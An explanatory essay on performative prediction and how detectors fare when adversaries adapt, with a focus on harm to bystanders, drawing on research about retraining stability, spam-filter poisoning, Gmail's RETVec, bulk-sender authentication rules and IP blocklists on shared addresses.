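A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which takes into account the reaction each model would provoke. In strategic classification, this is the Stackelberg solution. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that results from its own deployment, so retraining on that data returns the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data contains no evidence against the model. Another model that provoked a different reaction might still do better.

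Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature *X* is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts that the coin will land heads with probability ½ + θ*X*. The actual probability is ½ + μ*X* + εθ*X*, where μ is the bias that exists regardless of the prediction and ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. The model's loss is the squared difference between prediction and result.

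Once the operator has deployed θ, the data show a bias of μ + εθ, and retraining sets the new θ to that value. The model is stable when θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε). Finding the optimal model requires letting the coin's bias vary with θ. The expected loss is then ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2 and *X* is +1. The stable model has θ = 0.25 and predicts heads 75% of the time, which matches how often heads comes up. The optimal model has θ = 0.33 and predicts heads 83% of the time, but heads comes up only 77% of the time. Although the optimal model overstates the chance of heads, its loss is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because it makes heads more likely than the stable model does, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as distinct from learning.

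A detector's operator can unintentionally change the population the detector classifies. If the customers it most often flags by mistake close their accounts, the remaining customers are easier to classify and the average loss falls. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) describe a loop of this type in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works. A group's share of the training data shrinks with each round and in extreme cases reaches zero.

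### When retraining settles down

Retraining on the latest data is formally called *repeated risk minimisation*. In each round the operator chooses θₜ₊₁ as the model with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ). Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the *sensitivity* of the distribution map. If the parameters move by some distance, the data move by at most ε times that distance, measured by the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. The number β limits how much the loss's gradient, its slope as the parameters change, can differ between two similar data points. The number γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point (*strong convexity*). In words, people must react weakly enough compared with how firmly the data determine the best model.

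The proof compares two starting models. The data they produce differ by at most ε times the distance between the models, so the gradients differ by at most εβ times that distance. Strong convexity then limits the distance between the two retrained models to εβ/γ times the original distance. If that factor is one half, ten rounds of retraining remove more than 99.9% of the distance to the stable model. With one further condition on the loss, the stable model is also close to the optimal one, so an operator who keeps retraining ends up near the best it could do.

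Perdomo and colleagues tested this with a simulated lender. They used real borrowers' records, but a formula determined how applicants changed features such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and failed to converge when they responded strongly.

Retraining can also fail to settle in very simple settings. Suppose a model forecasts a single number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if θ is above ½ and 1 if it is below, much as drivers avoid a road that is forecast to be busy. An operator who forecasts 1 sees a 0 and retrains to 0, then sees a 1 and retrains to 1, and the cycle repeats forever. This is the line that jumps over the diagonal, and no forecast is stable. The optimal forecast is ½, although the outcome is always 0 or 1.

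Perdomo and colleagues give another example, with a loss that isn't strongly convex, in which retraining flips between 1 and −1 forever, no matter how little the data respond.

### A threshold that never settles

The last section's worked example, in the version where only adversaries can adapt, shows how such a failure could affect a detector. Suppose every adversary who can get below the threshold with a disguise of up to 1 point stops just below it, and the rest don't try. The operator can move the threshold in steps of 0.1. After each round, it learns who the adversaries were and picks the threshold that would have made the fewest errors on that round's data.

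The threshold starts at 1.5. The 24.2% of adversaries with true scores between 1.5 and 2.5 lower their scores to just below it. On the resulting data, a threshold of 1.4 would catch all of these adversaries and flag only another 1.4% of bystanders, so the operator lowers it to 1.4. The adversaries then move to just below 1.4, and this repeats until the threshold reaches 1.0.

By then, lowering the threshold another step to 0.9 looks worse than raising it to 2.0. A threshold of 0.9 would flag 18.4% of bystanders and miss 1.8% of adversaries, for a total of 20.2%. But the adversaries with true scores between 1.0 and 2.0 have all moved below 1.0, so only bystanders still appear between those scores. Raising the threshold to 2.0 would spare all of these bystanders without missing any more adversaries in the data, and the total would be only 18.1%. The operator raises it, and half of all adversaries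 then get through. In the next round's data, these adversaries are crowded just below 2.0, and a threshold of 1.5 looks best again.

| Threshold | Bystanders flagged | Misses the operator expected | Adversaries actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.4 | 8.1% | 5.5% | 27.4% |
| 1.3 | 9.7% | 4.5% | 24.2% |
| 1.2 | 11.5% | 3.6% | 21.2% |
| 1.1 | 13.6% | 2.9% | 18.4% |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
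| 2.0 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 50.0% |

No threshold is stable here, whatever the operator's weights or the base rate. Adversaries stop just below the threshold, which always leaves a gap above it containing only bystanders, so raising the threshold by a point always looks better to the operator than keeping it. The choice of 0.1 steps matters less, though finer steps lengthen the cycle and raise the average share of bystanders flagged from 9.7% towards 10.8%.

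The adversaries react gradually in this example, since a small change in the threshold changes the data only slightly. The theorem doesn't apply because the loss is a count of errors, which is neither smooth nor strongly convex. Many detectors learn their scores with a smoother loss, and those scores may well stabilize with retraining. The risk of instability is presumably greater when someone then tunes the threshold by counting errors.

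The example also assumes that adversaries have fully adapted before the operator collects its data. In another survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that the basic theory doesn't specify how long adaptation takes, and that loan applicants might need years. If adversaries adapt slowly, then for a while the classifier misses about as much as the operator expected.

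| Operator's policy | Bystanders flagged | Adversaries missed | Share of everyone misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 1.5, before anyone adapts | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Keep 1.5 after adversaries adapt | 6.7% | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| Refit every round (average over the cycle) | 9.7% | 26.8% | 18.3% |
| Keep 1.0, the performative optimum | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Refitting flags nearly 50% more bystanders than leaving the threshold alone, and it lowers the overall error rate by only half a percentage point. Stopping at 1.0 would reduce errors much more, but bystanders would fare even worse.

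In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) offer a way to reach stability by randomising over several models. They assume nothing about how people respond, which matters because responses often jump when a decision depends on a cutoff. In Wisconsin, for example, schools help pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

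Their method needs a learning algorithm with vanishing *regret*, meaning that over time its average loss is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight on the same data. A random draw from all the models such an algorithm has deployed is then approximately stable. In the alternating example, an operator could refit to all its past data instead of only the latest round. Starting from 0, it would forecast 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, ½ and so on, approaching ½. But approximate stability only guarantees that no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the same data, and it doesn't limit how many bystanders the randomly drawn model flags.

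### Why stability says nothing about who bears the errors

The loss is an average over everyone, so an error that harms a bystander counts differently from one that benefits an adversary only if the operator has given them different weights. In the worked example, once adversaries have adapted, thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5 have exactly the same performative risk, and both misclassify 18.8% of people. At 0.5 the detector flags 30.9% of bystanders and misses 6.7% of adversaries, while at 1.5 it flags 6.7% of bystanders and misses 30.9% of adversaries.

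Stable models can differ in the same way. In strategic classification, they are the Nash equilibria described in the last section. When bystanders can disguise themselves too, every threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 is therefore stable, although thresholds near 0.5 are much harsher on bystanders and those near 1.0 let more adversaries through. An operator whose retraining has stopped at any of these thresholds would see no reason in its data to move. The loss also excludes what bystanders spend on disguise.

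The average can also hide differences among bystanders. Fybish and Susnjak report that repeated retraining tends to make models rely more and more on the majority, and that a model that was fair in training can become unfair once people react to it. To protect smaller groups, some researchers therefore combine retraining with *distributionally robust optimisation*, which guards against the worst case within a range of possible populations. An operator could also give more weight to the error of flagging a bystander. Either way, someone has to decide before retraining begins how much bystanders matter, because convergence doesn't determine that.

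### Shifts with other causes and errors nobody sees

In the models so far, the detector causes every change in the data. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, allow for other causes, such as seasons, policy changes and market forces. In their model the data in round *t* are a mixture, (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ, where Pₜ is a component that doesn't react to the model and αₜ is its share. The convergence condition relaxes to ε < γ/((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest share in any round. If at least half the data never react, the rest can react twice as strongly without breaking this condition. For a detector, bystanders who can't adapt belong to Pₜ, like the honest senders in the spam model of Dong and colleagues. They couldn't stop the threshold above from cycling, because its loss breaks the theorem's other conditions.

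If the outside component changes, the stable point moves too, and retraining has to keep following it. Lee and Zrnic simulated both cases using the records of 30,000 credit card customers. A larger outside component helped retraining stay close to the stable model when that component was fixed, but made things worse when it varied at random. So an operator whose detector keeps deteriorating can't conclude from that alone that adversaries are adapting.

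Unlike the operator in the threshold example, real operators also rarely learn the truth about everyone. A lender never finds out whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies this problem and gives a small example of how bad the result can be. Every applicant in the example would repay. A tenth of them have a feature *x* = 1 and the rest have *x* = −1. The lender scores each applicant as θ*x*, accepts scores of zero or more, and can choose any θ from zero up to some maximum.

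With any θ above zero, the lender accepts only the applicants with *x* = 1. They all repay, so retraining picks the largest θ available. The lender keeps rejecting the other nine-tenths, so it never gets data showing that this is a mistake. If it could see how everyone would have behaved, it would choose θ = 0 and accept them all.

Nobody in this example adapts, so an operator could flag 90% of bystanders round after round without any adversary causing it. Its retraining data would contain no false positives unless some of the people it flagged proved their innocence. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest setting a range for how likely each rejected applicant is to repay, and training against the worst case within that range. In a simulated lending test, this performed nearly as well as retraining with complete information.

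In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a model trained on people who have reacted to it will work on new people. They find that the more people in the sample change in response to predictions, the weaker the guarantee of how well the model will work on everyone else. In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. A bank might face a similar problem if it tested a fraud detector in one region, where fraudsters hadn't bothered to study it, and then used it everywhere.

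Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their guarantee with German labour records, because job centres can use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training. In a group of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 changed at least one recorded feature within 14 days. Under the guarantee, a retrained model's loss on new people would exceed its loss on the training data by at most about 0.30 on the standard logistic loss scale. The 3% who had changed accounted for 0.29 of this, and the limited sample size for 0.01. The real gap may be far smaller, because this upper limit has to cover very unfavourable cases. The researchers call the exercise an illustration because a real application would need historical records of predictions, which are usually unavailable.

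### How little anyone has measured

Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a distribution map in the real world, by deploying a series of models and observing the data that followed each one. Such a record would cover only the models that had been deployed, and collecting it would be slow and possibly expensive or unethical. Most experiments instead take a fixed set of real records and add a formula for how people react, as the lending simulations above do. These experiments can show that an algorithm works when people react as assumed, but not how spammers or fraudsters really behave.

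There are some exceptions, mostly where a prediction changes what happens to people but not their recorded features, as when pupils at risk of not graduating get help. Adversaries who disguise themselves change their recorded features but not the outcome being predicted. Fybish and Susnjak likewise conclude that researchers have demonstrated many proposed remedies only on theoretical models or synthetic data, and call for comparisons in real cases.

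Even an operator with good records may struggle to tell whether its detector caused a shift in its data. Fybish and Susnjak's method, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, is meant to distinguish shifts caused by the detector from those with outside causes. It requires the operator to deliberately misclassify some incoming cases. To find out whether adversaries are adapting, the operator might therefore have to flag people it believes are innocent.

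## Spam filters and legitimate email

Spam filtering is one of the few areas where researchers have retrained a working detector on adversaries' messages and then counted the legitimate emails it blocked. Each of these false positives harms two bystanders, the sender and the recipient who never sees the email. Most of the experiments are old, but the filters they used are simple enough to work through by hand.

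### From word counts to a spam score

Graham (2002) recalls spending about six months writing spam-filtering rules by hand in *A Plan for Spam*, the essay that made statistical filters popular. One rule, which looked for the word "click", caught 79.7% of his spam and flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. The last few per cent of spam were much harder to recognise, and he flagged more legitimate mail as he made the rules stricter. He then turned to *Bayesian filtering*, which uses old mail to estimate how strongly each word suggests spam.

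The filter starts with a pile of spam and a pile of legitimate messages. If a share *s* of the spam contains a word and a share *h* of the legitimate mail does, then

word score = *s* ÷ (*s* + *h*)

A score near 1 suggests spam and a score near 0 suggests legitimate mail. To judge a new message, the filter multiplies its words' scores together to get *P*, multiplies together one minus each score to get *Q*, and calculates

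message score = *P* ÷ (*P* + *Q*)

Graham's spam filter treated each word in a message as independent evidence. Words aren't quite independent, but the method works well in practice. The filter combined the 15 word scores furthest from 0.5 and flagged the message if the result was above 0.9.

Suppose each pile holds 1,000 messages, and a colleague writes to arrange a meeting on Thursday about a supplier's discount. The numbers below are invented.

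| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam with it, before | Word score, before | Spam with it, after | Word score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| discount | 100 | 300 | 0.75 | 300 | 0.75 |
| meeting | 180 | 20 | 0.10 | 420 | 0.70 |
| Thursday | 200 | 50 | 0.20 | 600 | 0.75 |
| Whole message | | | 0.08 | | 0.95 |

At first *P* is 0.75 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.015 and *Q* is 0.25 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.18, so the message scores 0.08 and gets through. Spammers then discover that the words "meeting" and "Thursday" help their mail past the filter, and start adding them. This only lets in more spam until recipients report it and the operator retrains the filter on it. The filter then treats the two words as signs of spam, so the colleague's email scores 0.95 and goes to the spam folder, although the colleague has done nothing differently.

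Graham guarded against such errors by counting each appearance of a word in legitimate mail twice. With that correction, the email scores 0.72 after retraining and still gets through. He thought that for most users, missing a legitimate email was about ten times as bad as receiving a spam email. In the earlier example with two bell curves, an operator with that weighting would lower its threshold slightly when adversaries adapt, from 2.27 to 2.15, and the share of bystanders flagged would rise from 1.2% to 1.6%. Graham also saw that false positives become more dangerous as filters improve, because people stop checking a spam folder that almost never contains real mail.

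Bayesian filters also count evidence that an email is legitimate. One legitimate email to Graham contained "color" and "California", which had spam probabilities of 0.92 and 0.84, but words like "continuation" and "describe" (both 0.01) easily outweighed them. He wanted each user to have a separate filter, because spammers can't easily guess which words are common in one person's mail. On his own mail, his filter missed fewer than five spams in a thousand and had no false positives. According to Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering*, the better of two filters from 1998 caught 92% of spam and had 1.16% false positives. Graham's filter and the 1998 filter sorted different people's mail, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a better method can reduce both missed spam and false positives.

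### Poisoning a filter on purpose

Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, tested what happens when spammers add ordinary words to their messages. They took a public collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams, and added to each spam 102 words chosen at random from the 1,000 most common in English. They then trained and tested two versions of a Bayesian filter on the result, one that used every word and one that first discarded the least informative words.

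Precision, the share of flagged messages that were spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1% in the first version and from 94.5% to 84.5% in the second. The filter caught nearly all the spam in every run, so precision must have fallen because it flagged more legitimate messages. Judging from these figures, the number of legitimate messages flagged rose from about 87 to 235 in the first version and from about 28 to 88 in the second, so the false-positive rate roughly tripled.

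Poisoning the filters didn't help the spammers. The unpoisoned filters missed about two of the 481 spams, and the poisoned ones caught them all. Stern and colleagues pointed out that the attack would need all the biggest spammers to cooperate, but any one of them could get more mail delivered by leaving the poisoning to the others. The attack would also take a long time to affect a filter that had already learned from plenty of clean mail. They didn't consider it an immediate danger.

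*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) studied attackers who want a filter to mark legitimate email as spam, either to make people give up on the filter or to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid for a contract. The researchers tested attacks on SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. It sorts mail into legitimate, unsure and spam, with default thresholds of 0.15 and 0.9. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on everyone's mail, and that the attacker can send messages with any text but can't control their headers or stop the organisation from labelling them as spam.

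The simplest version is a *dictionary attack*, in which each attack message contains a whole dictionary. The test mail came from a collection of 92,189 messages based on the archive of the energy company Enron. Adding 101 attack messages to a training set of 10,000 gave the attacker control of about 1% of it. When each attack message contained 90,000 words taken from internet discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. A standard English dictionary did less damage because it lacks slang and common misspellings.

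The attack is less subtle than the 1% figure makes it sound, because each message is enormous. When attack messages made up 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. A person who looked at one would notice something odd, and a program that checked message length would detect it.

A *focused attack* needs fewer words. The attacker guesses words that a particular future email will contain, such as the names of a competitor and its products, and sends spam containing them. With 300 attack messages and an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words in the target email changed how the filter classified it in 60% of cases.

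Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. The first trains small filters with and without each new message, and keeps the message out of the training data if including it makes the filter noticeably worse at classifying other mail. This caught every dictionary attack message and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spams. But it couldn't detect focused attacks, because they damage the classification of an email that hasn't arrived yet.

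The second defence resets the thresholds after each round of training, using mail held back for the purpose. An attack that raises every message's score then shouldn't matter, because spam still scores higher than legitimate mail. With this defence the filter never flagged legitimate mail as spam. But even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the training set, the filter marked almost all spam as unsure, so users would have had to sort most of their spam themselves.

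Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) tested the first defence further in *The security of machine learning*, using inboxes of about 1,000 messages. The attacker again controlled 1% of the training mail.

| Training mail | Legitimate mail delivered | Legitimate mail marked unsure | Legitimate mail flagged as spam | Spam flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% |
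| English dictionary attack, no defence | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Discussion-group dictionary attack, no defence | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Attack with every possible word, no defence | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |
| Any of these attacks, or none, with the defence | 95% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 87% |

Even when nobody attacks, the defence raises the share of legitimate mail that the filter fails to deliver normally from about 3% to 5% (first and last rows), because it throws away some useful training messages. The filter also catches more spam with the defence, so the operator may think it worthwhile. Training took about a hundred times as long, and the researchers warned that the defence might reject training examples of new kinds of spam because they differ from the old ones. Against a focused attack by someone who knew every word of the target email, the defence helped only a little, reducing the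 share of targets sent to the spam folder from 86% to 66%.

### Why the attacks stayed in the laboratory

Justin Mason, one of the researchers behind the 2004 experiment, wrote in a message to the SpamBayes mailing list that he hadn't seen spammers use these attacks in the four years since (Mason 2008, *interesting paper*). One person's impression is weak evidence, but it fits spammers' incentives. They earn money when people read their messages, and poisoning a filter this way makes it catch more of those messages.

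Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed the published experiments and concluded that poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable". He noticed that companies selling Bayesian filters tended to say poisoning didn't work, while companies selling other kinds said it did. In his own earlier experiment, only 0.04% of spam messages padded with random words got past a filter. He could get much more spam through by sending one user 10,000 spams with hidden images that showed him when a message had got past the filter, but blocking remote images stops this attack.

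He also tried flooding a filter with spams that each contained a single made-up word, to dilute the evidence against real spam words. He needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spams delivered. Bystanders did slightly better, because the filter became more lenient and stopped flagging one of the few legitimate messages it had misclassified.

Graham-Cumming advised retraining regularly, citing research by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek in which retraining stopped attacks meant to get spam delivered, even when the new training data contained the spammers' added words. But retraining also made "meeting" and "Thursday" suspicious in the example above, so the usual response to evasion can harm legitimate senders. Whether it does in practice depends on how many other clues the filter has. Stern and colleagues suggested giving less weight to words that a stranger could easily guess,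 and more to words particular to one user's mail.

### Evasion without retraining

As in the earlier examples, legitimate mail should be unaffected if spammers adapt and the filter's operator doesn't respond. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, simulated this with 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam. Their spammer could add one word to each spam message to fool a Bayesian filter trained on unaltered mail. The filter missed far more spam, but its false-positive rate didn't change. The unchanged rate follows from the set-up, so it confirms the arithmetic but isn't evidence about real spammers.

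They also built a filter that accounts for the spammer's changes. It estimates which original messages a spammer could have turned into the one received, and how likely each change would be. This filter made fewer errors of both kinds than the ordinary one, and its false-positive rate was lower even than the ordinary filter's rate before any attack. The simulated spammer nearly always adds a word, because doing so takes little effort, so the new filter assigns a low probability to spam arriving unaltered. When a legitimate email happens to look like unaltered spam, the filter therefore gives that resemblance little weight.

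Adaptation can help bystanders if the operator understands it well enough. The advantage shrank as the filter became less certain about the spammer's behaviour. A spammer who altered nothing would presumably benefit from the same leniency as legitimate senders. The researchers also varied the penalty for flagging a legitimate message from one to ten times the penalty for missing a spam. A higher penalty led to fewer false positives and more missed spam.

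The review-spam experiment by Hardt and colleagues provides less evidence about bystanders, because they reported only overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether honest reviewers gained or lost. They used 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site for recommending places. They rated how hard it would be for a spammer to change each of 15 features. Adding words is easy, for instance, but removing a web address defeats the purpose of the message. They then simulated spammers who made whatever changes were worthwhile. Their algorithm kept its advantage over a standard classifier even when it had the difficulty ratings somewhat wrong. Honest reviewers could still be harmed, because a classifier that relies on features spammers need to keep will count web addresses and phone numbers against a review, and an honest person recommending a restaurant might include both.

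### Better detection at Gmail

Spammers still use ordinary words to disguise their messages. Google (2023) lists "keyword stuffing" among the tricks it sees, along with invisible characters and *homoglyphs*, which are characters that look alike, such as a Latin "a" and a Cyrillic "а". Google responded with RETVec, a new *text vectoriser*, the part of a classifier that turns words into numbers. RETVec raised the detection rate of Gmail's spam classifier by 38% and cut its false-positive rate by 19.4%.

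Many older vectorisers, which turn words into numbers for a classifier, look words up in a fixed vocabulary, so a deliberate misspelling can turn a telltale word into an unknown one. RETVec (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead encodes each character in binary, and a small neural network turns the result into a list of 256 numbers. The researchers trained that network on words from 157 languages, with up to a quarter of the characters in a word altered, so that a misspelt word gets nearly the same numbers as the original. In their tests, classifiers using RETVec were up to 15% more resilient than others when a fifth of the words contained typing errors.

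This may also explain the drop in false positives. Honest people make typing errors too, and a filter that can't recognise a misspelt word may either ignore it or learn to associate misspellings with spam. If the filter recognises the intended word, it can treat the error as harmless. Google didn't break its figures down in a way that would test this explanation.

The RETVec figures must refer to one of Gmail's several classifiers, not to Gmail as a whole. Google reported in *Spam does not bring us joy* (Kumaran, 2019) and *Email that keeps your private information safe* that Gmail's defences together blocked over 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and detection can't rise by 38% from there. If the 38% is a relative increase, the classifier caught at most 72% of spam before the change. It also flagged 19.4% fewer legitimate messages afterwards, but Google didn't say how many messages that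 was.

Even so, RETVec is good evidence that bystanders aren't always harmed when adversaries adapt. After spammers changed their behaviour, Google responded with a better detector rather than a stricter threshold, and Gmail both missed less spam and misclassified less legitimate email. RETVec also cut the computing power the classifier needed by 83%, and Google released it publicly.

More recent figures show that less harmful mail is reaching people, but not whether more legitimate mail is going missing. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* describes a large language model trained on phishing, malware and spam, which blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times as many user reports each day. Users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of that holiday season than a year earlier.

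### New rules for legitimate senders

Providers also judge a message by who sent it. They have long kept blocklists of internet addresses that send spam, and in February 2024 Google and Yahoo began to require more proof of identity from bulk senders. Google defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Microsoft followed in May 2025 with similar rules for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer addresses, such as those at Outlook.com.

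A bulk sender must now set up three kinds of authentication. SPF is a public list of the servers that may send mail for a domain. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature to each message. DMARC checks that the sender's visible address matches the domain that passed one of those tests, and publishes a policy for messages that fail. Google and Yahoo also require marketing messages to include a one-click unsubscribe option.

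Authentication is a response to adaptation, since spammers and fraudsters forge other people's addresses to get past filters and fool recipients. It makes forgery harder, but a spammer can register a new domain and authenticate that. The unsubscribe rule, by contrast, deals mainly with lawful marketing that people are tired of receiving, so the burden it puts on honest companies isn't really a result of adversaries' behaviour.

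Setting up authentication takes about as much work for a domain that sends 5,000 messages a day as for one that sends five million, so it is a clear case of social burden that falls more heavily on small organisations. Senders also have to keep up with several providers. Spam Resource's *ISP Deliverability Guide* (2026) to Gmail is part of a series with separate guides for Yahoo, Microsoft, Comcast, Apple and others. A large retailer can pay somebody to follow all this, while a sports club probably relies on a volunteer. Even correctly authenticated mail can fail the checks when a mailing list forwards it, because it then arrives from a different server and the list may have altered the signed text.

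Complaint limits are also harder on small senders. Google calculates each sender's spam rate daily and recommends keeping it below 0.1% and never letting it reach 0.3%, according to Leave Me Alone, a company that helps people unsubscribe from mailing lists. Suppose that on average one recipient in a thousand marks a sender's mail as spam. A sender who mails 100,000 people can expect about 100 complaints and will almost never get 300. A sender who mails 1,000 people reaches the limit with three complaints, and will get at least that many by chance about 8% of the time. With 200 recipients, a single complaint makes the rate 0.5%. Google may make allowances for such small numbers, but a small sender can't count on that.

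Leave Me Alone also notes that, under Google's rules, a sender who reaches the bulk threshold even once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. A charity that writes to 5,000 Gmail users one Christmas would therefore have to meet the bulk requirements all year round.

Data on how much legitimate mail fails to reach inboxes is harder to find. In *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says*, Alaa reports figures from Validity, a company that sells services to email marketers. The share of mail reaching Gmail inboxes fell from 90.97% to 81.57% between the first and third quarters of 2026, so the share that didn't reach them doubled. Some of that mail was presumably unwanted, so this isn't a false-positive rate. The drop could come from stricter filtering, worse behaviour by senders or a change in the mix of senders, and an average doesn't show whether small senders fared worse.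 SMTPedia, the trade site that published Alaa's report, also reported in November 2026 that Outlook.com was bouncing mail from domains without DMARC. If that applies to senders of fewer than 5,000 messages a day, many more small senders will have to comply.

Some senders may be able to bypass the filter. In August, Campbell (2026) reported in *Gmail verification program lets political campaigns escape its spam filter* on an exemption for campaigns that verify their identity. The exemption protects these campaigns from false positives without changing the filter for anyone else, but it also gives spammers a reason to pose as campaigns.

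## Blocked internet addresses shared by many users

Websites, like email providers, judge traffic by where it comes from. Every server that receives a request sees an *IP address*, the number that tells the network where to send the reply. A sender who wants a reply can't invent one, so the address is a convenient stand-in for a person. Websites refuse requests from addresses on *blocklists* of known sources of abuse. They also use *rate limiting*, which slows down or turns away any address that sends too many requests in a given time. Both are simple detectors that rely on each address belonging to one household or business.

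That assumption is often false. IPv4, the older addressing system, has room for only about 4.3 billion addresses, and the regional registries that hand them out had used up their stocks by the early 2010s. Internet providers responded by making customers share addresses. Giotsas and Fayed's *One IP address, many users* describes the usual method, *carrier-grade network address translation* (CGNAT). A home router already lets a family's devices share one address. CGNAT adds another layer of sharing at the provider, so hundreds or thousands of customers can appear behind a single address, usually without knowing it. The newer system, IPv6, has enough addresses for everyone, but providers have been slow to adopt it.

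Many providers also assign addresses temporarily, then reassign them to other customers. An operator that blocks a shared address shuts out innocent people along with the culprit. If the provider has reassigned an address, blocking it may shut out an innocent person while the culprit continues from another address that isn't blocked.

### Innocent users on blocklists

*Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who kept having to solve CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from machines) on every site hosted by Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites. Someone else behind the same internet address was running a spam campaign. People on Cloudflare's forum advised getting a new address, but the researchers point out that this may be impossible or too expensive for many people.

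To find out how common this was, they collected 151 public blocklists over 83 days in 2019 and 2020. They detected shared addresses through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network whose programs answer short test messages. If programs with different identifiers answered from the same address at the same time, several people were using it. To detect reassignment, they used the logs of small measuring devices that volunteers keep at home. They picked 629 devices whose address changed at least about once a day, and assumed that the provider reassigned the surrounding block of 256 addresses as often.

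About 60% of the blocklists contained at least one shared address, and about 53% contained at least one that was reassigned to a different user daily. Of the 2.2 million listed addresses, 29,700 were shared and 22,700 were reassigned daily, or just over 1% each. The true figures are probably higher, because the BitTorrent method misses any address with fewer than two active BitTorrent users, and most of the measuring devices were in Europe and North America.

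The paper's best-known result is that a listing could affect as many as 78 legitimate users and could last as long as 44 days, though these maximums are separate and may not describe the same listing. For 68.5% of the shared addresses, the researchers detected only two users, but they could count only people on BitTorrent. The longer observation period was 44 days, so some listings may have lasted longer. On average, shared addresses came off a list within ten days and reassigned ones within three. Even three days is too long for an address that is reassigned daily, because after the first day the listing affects strangers instead of the culprit.

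Ramanathan and colleagues also surveyed 65 network operators. Of these, 85% used blocklists compiled by others, and 59% blocked listed addresses outright instead of treating a listing as one clue among several. Only 34 answered the questions about address reuse. Of those, 26 thought reassignment made blocklists less accurate, and 19 thought the same of carrier sharing. One operator checked its own addresses against blocklists before giving them to new customers.

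### Rate limits on crowded addresses

In a study Cloudflare published in October 2025, Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier to recognise shared addresses, because nothing in a web request reveals that its address is shared. To collect examples, they traced routes from over 9,000 home measuring devices to look for a second layer of address translation, and searched internet records for names containing terms like "cgnat". This gave them more than 200,000 CGNAT addresses. They added 180,000 addresses of VPNs and proxies, which pass on other people's traffic, and nearly 900,000 addresses each used by a single subscriber.

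The classifier relied mainly on diversity, because a thousand customers use more varied software and visit more varied sites than one busy machine does. In a test on parts of the network not included in its training data, the classifier labelled 98% of addresses correctly.

Giotsas and Fayed then compared how websites treated the two kinds of subscriber address. On average, 7% of requests from shared addresses looked automated, compared with 13.1% from other addresses. The medians were almost identical, at 4.8% and 4.7%. The averages differ because some unshared addresses send only automated traffic, while traffic from a shared address mixes bots with many people. Yet shared addresses were rate-limited three times as often, and each limit could affect hundreds of people.

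Cloudflare's own bot detection showed no such bias. The likely cause is the rules its customers set, which often count requests per address. A family sharing an address would rarely exceed a limit of 100 requests a minute, but a thousand people sharing one could exceed it through normal use.

People in Africa and South Asia are the most exposed, because the registries gave the largest blocks of addresses to organisations in North America and Europe decades ago. They are affected regardless of whether they did anything wrong, but the study doesn't show that adversaries' adaptation is the cause. Providers share addresses because they don't have enough of them, and a per-address limit would be harsh on the users of a crowded address even if no attacker had ever tried to avoid one.

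### Attackers borrow household addresses

When attackers rented servers in data centres, operators could block those addresses without affecting many ordinary people. *Using machine learning to detect bot attacks that leverage residential proxies* (AminAzad, Vargas and Martinetti, 2024) describes how attackers kept changing where they sent traffic from until it blended in with everyone else's. They now rent *residential proxies*, household devices that pass on a stranger's traffic so that it appears to come from the household's address. Customers can choose a country and switch to a new address for every request, so no single address sends enough requests to reach a rate limit.

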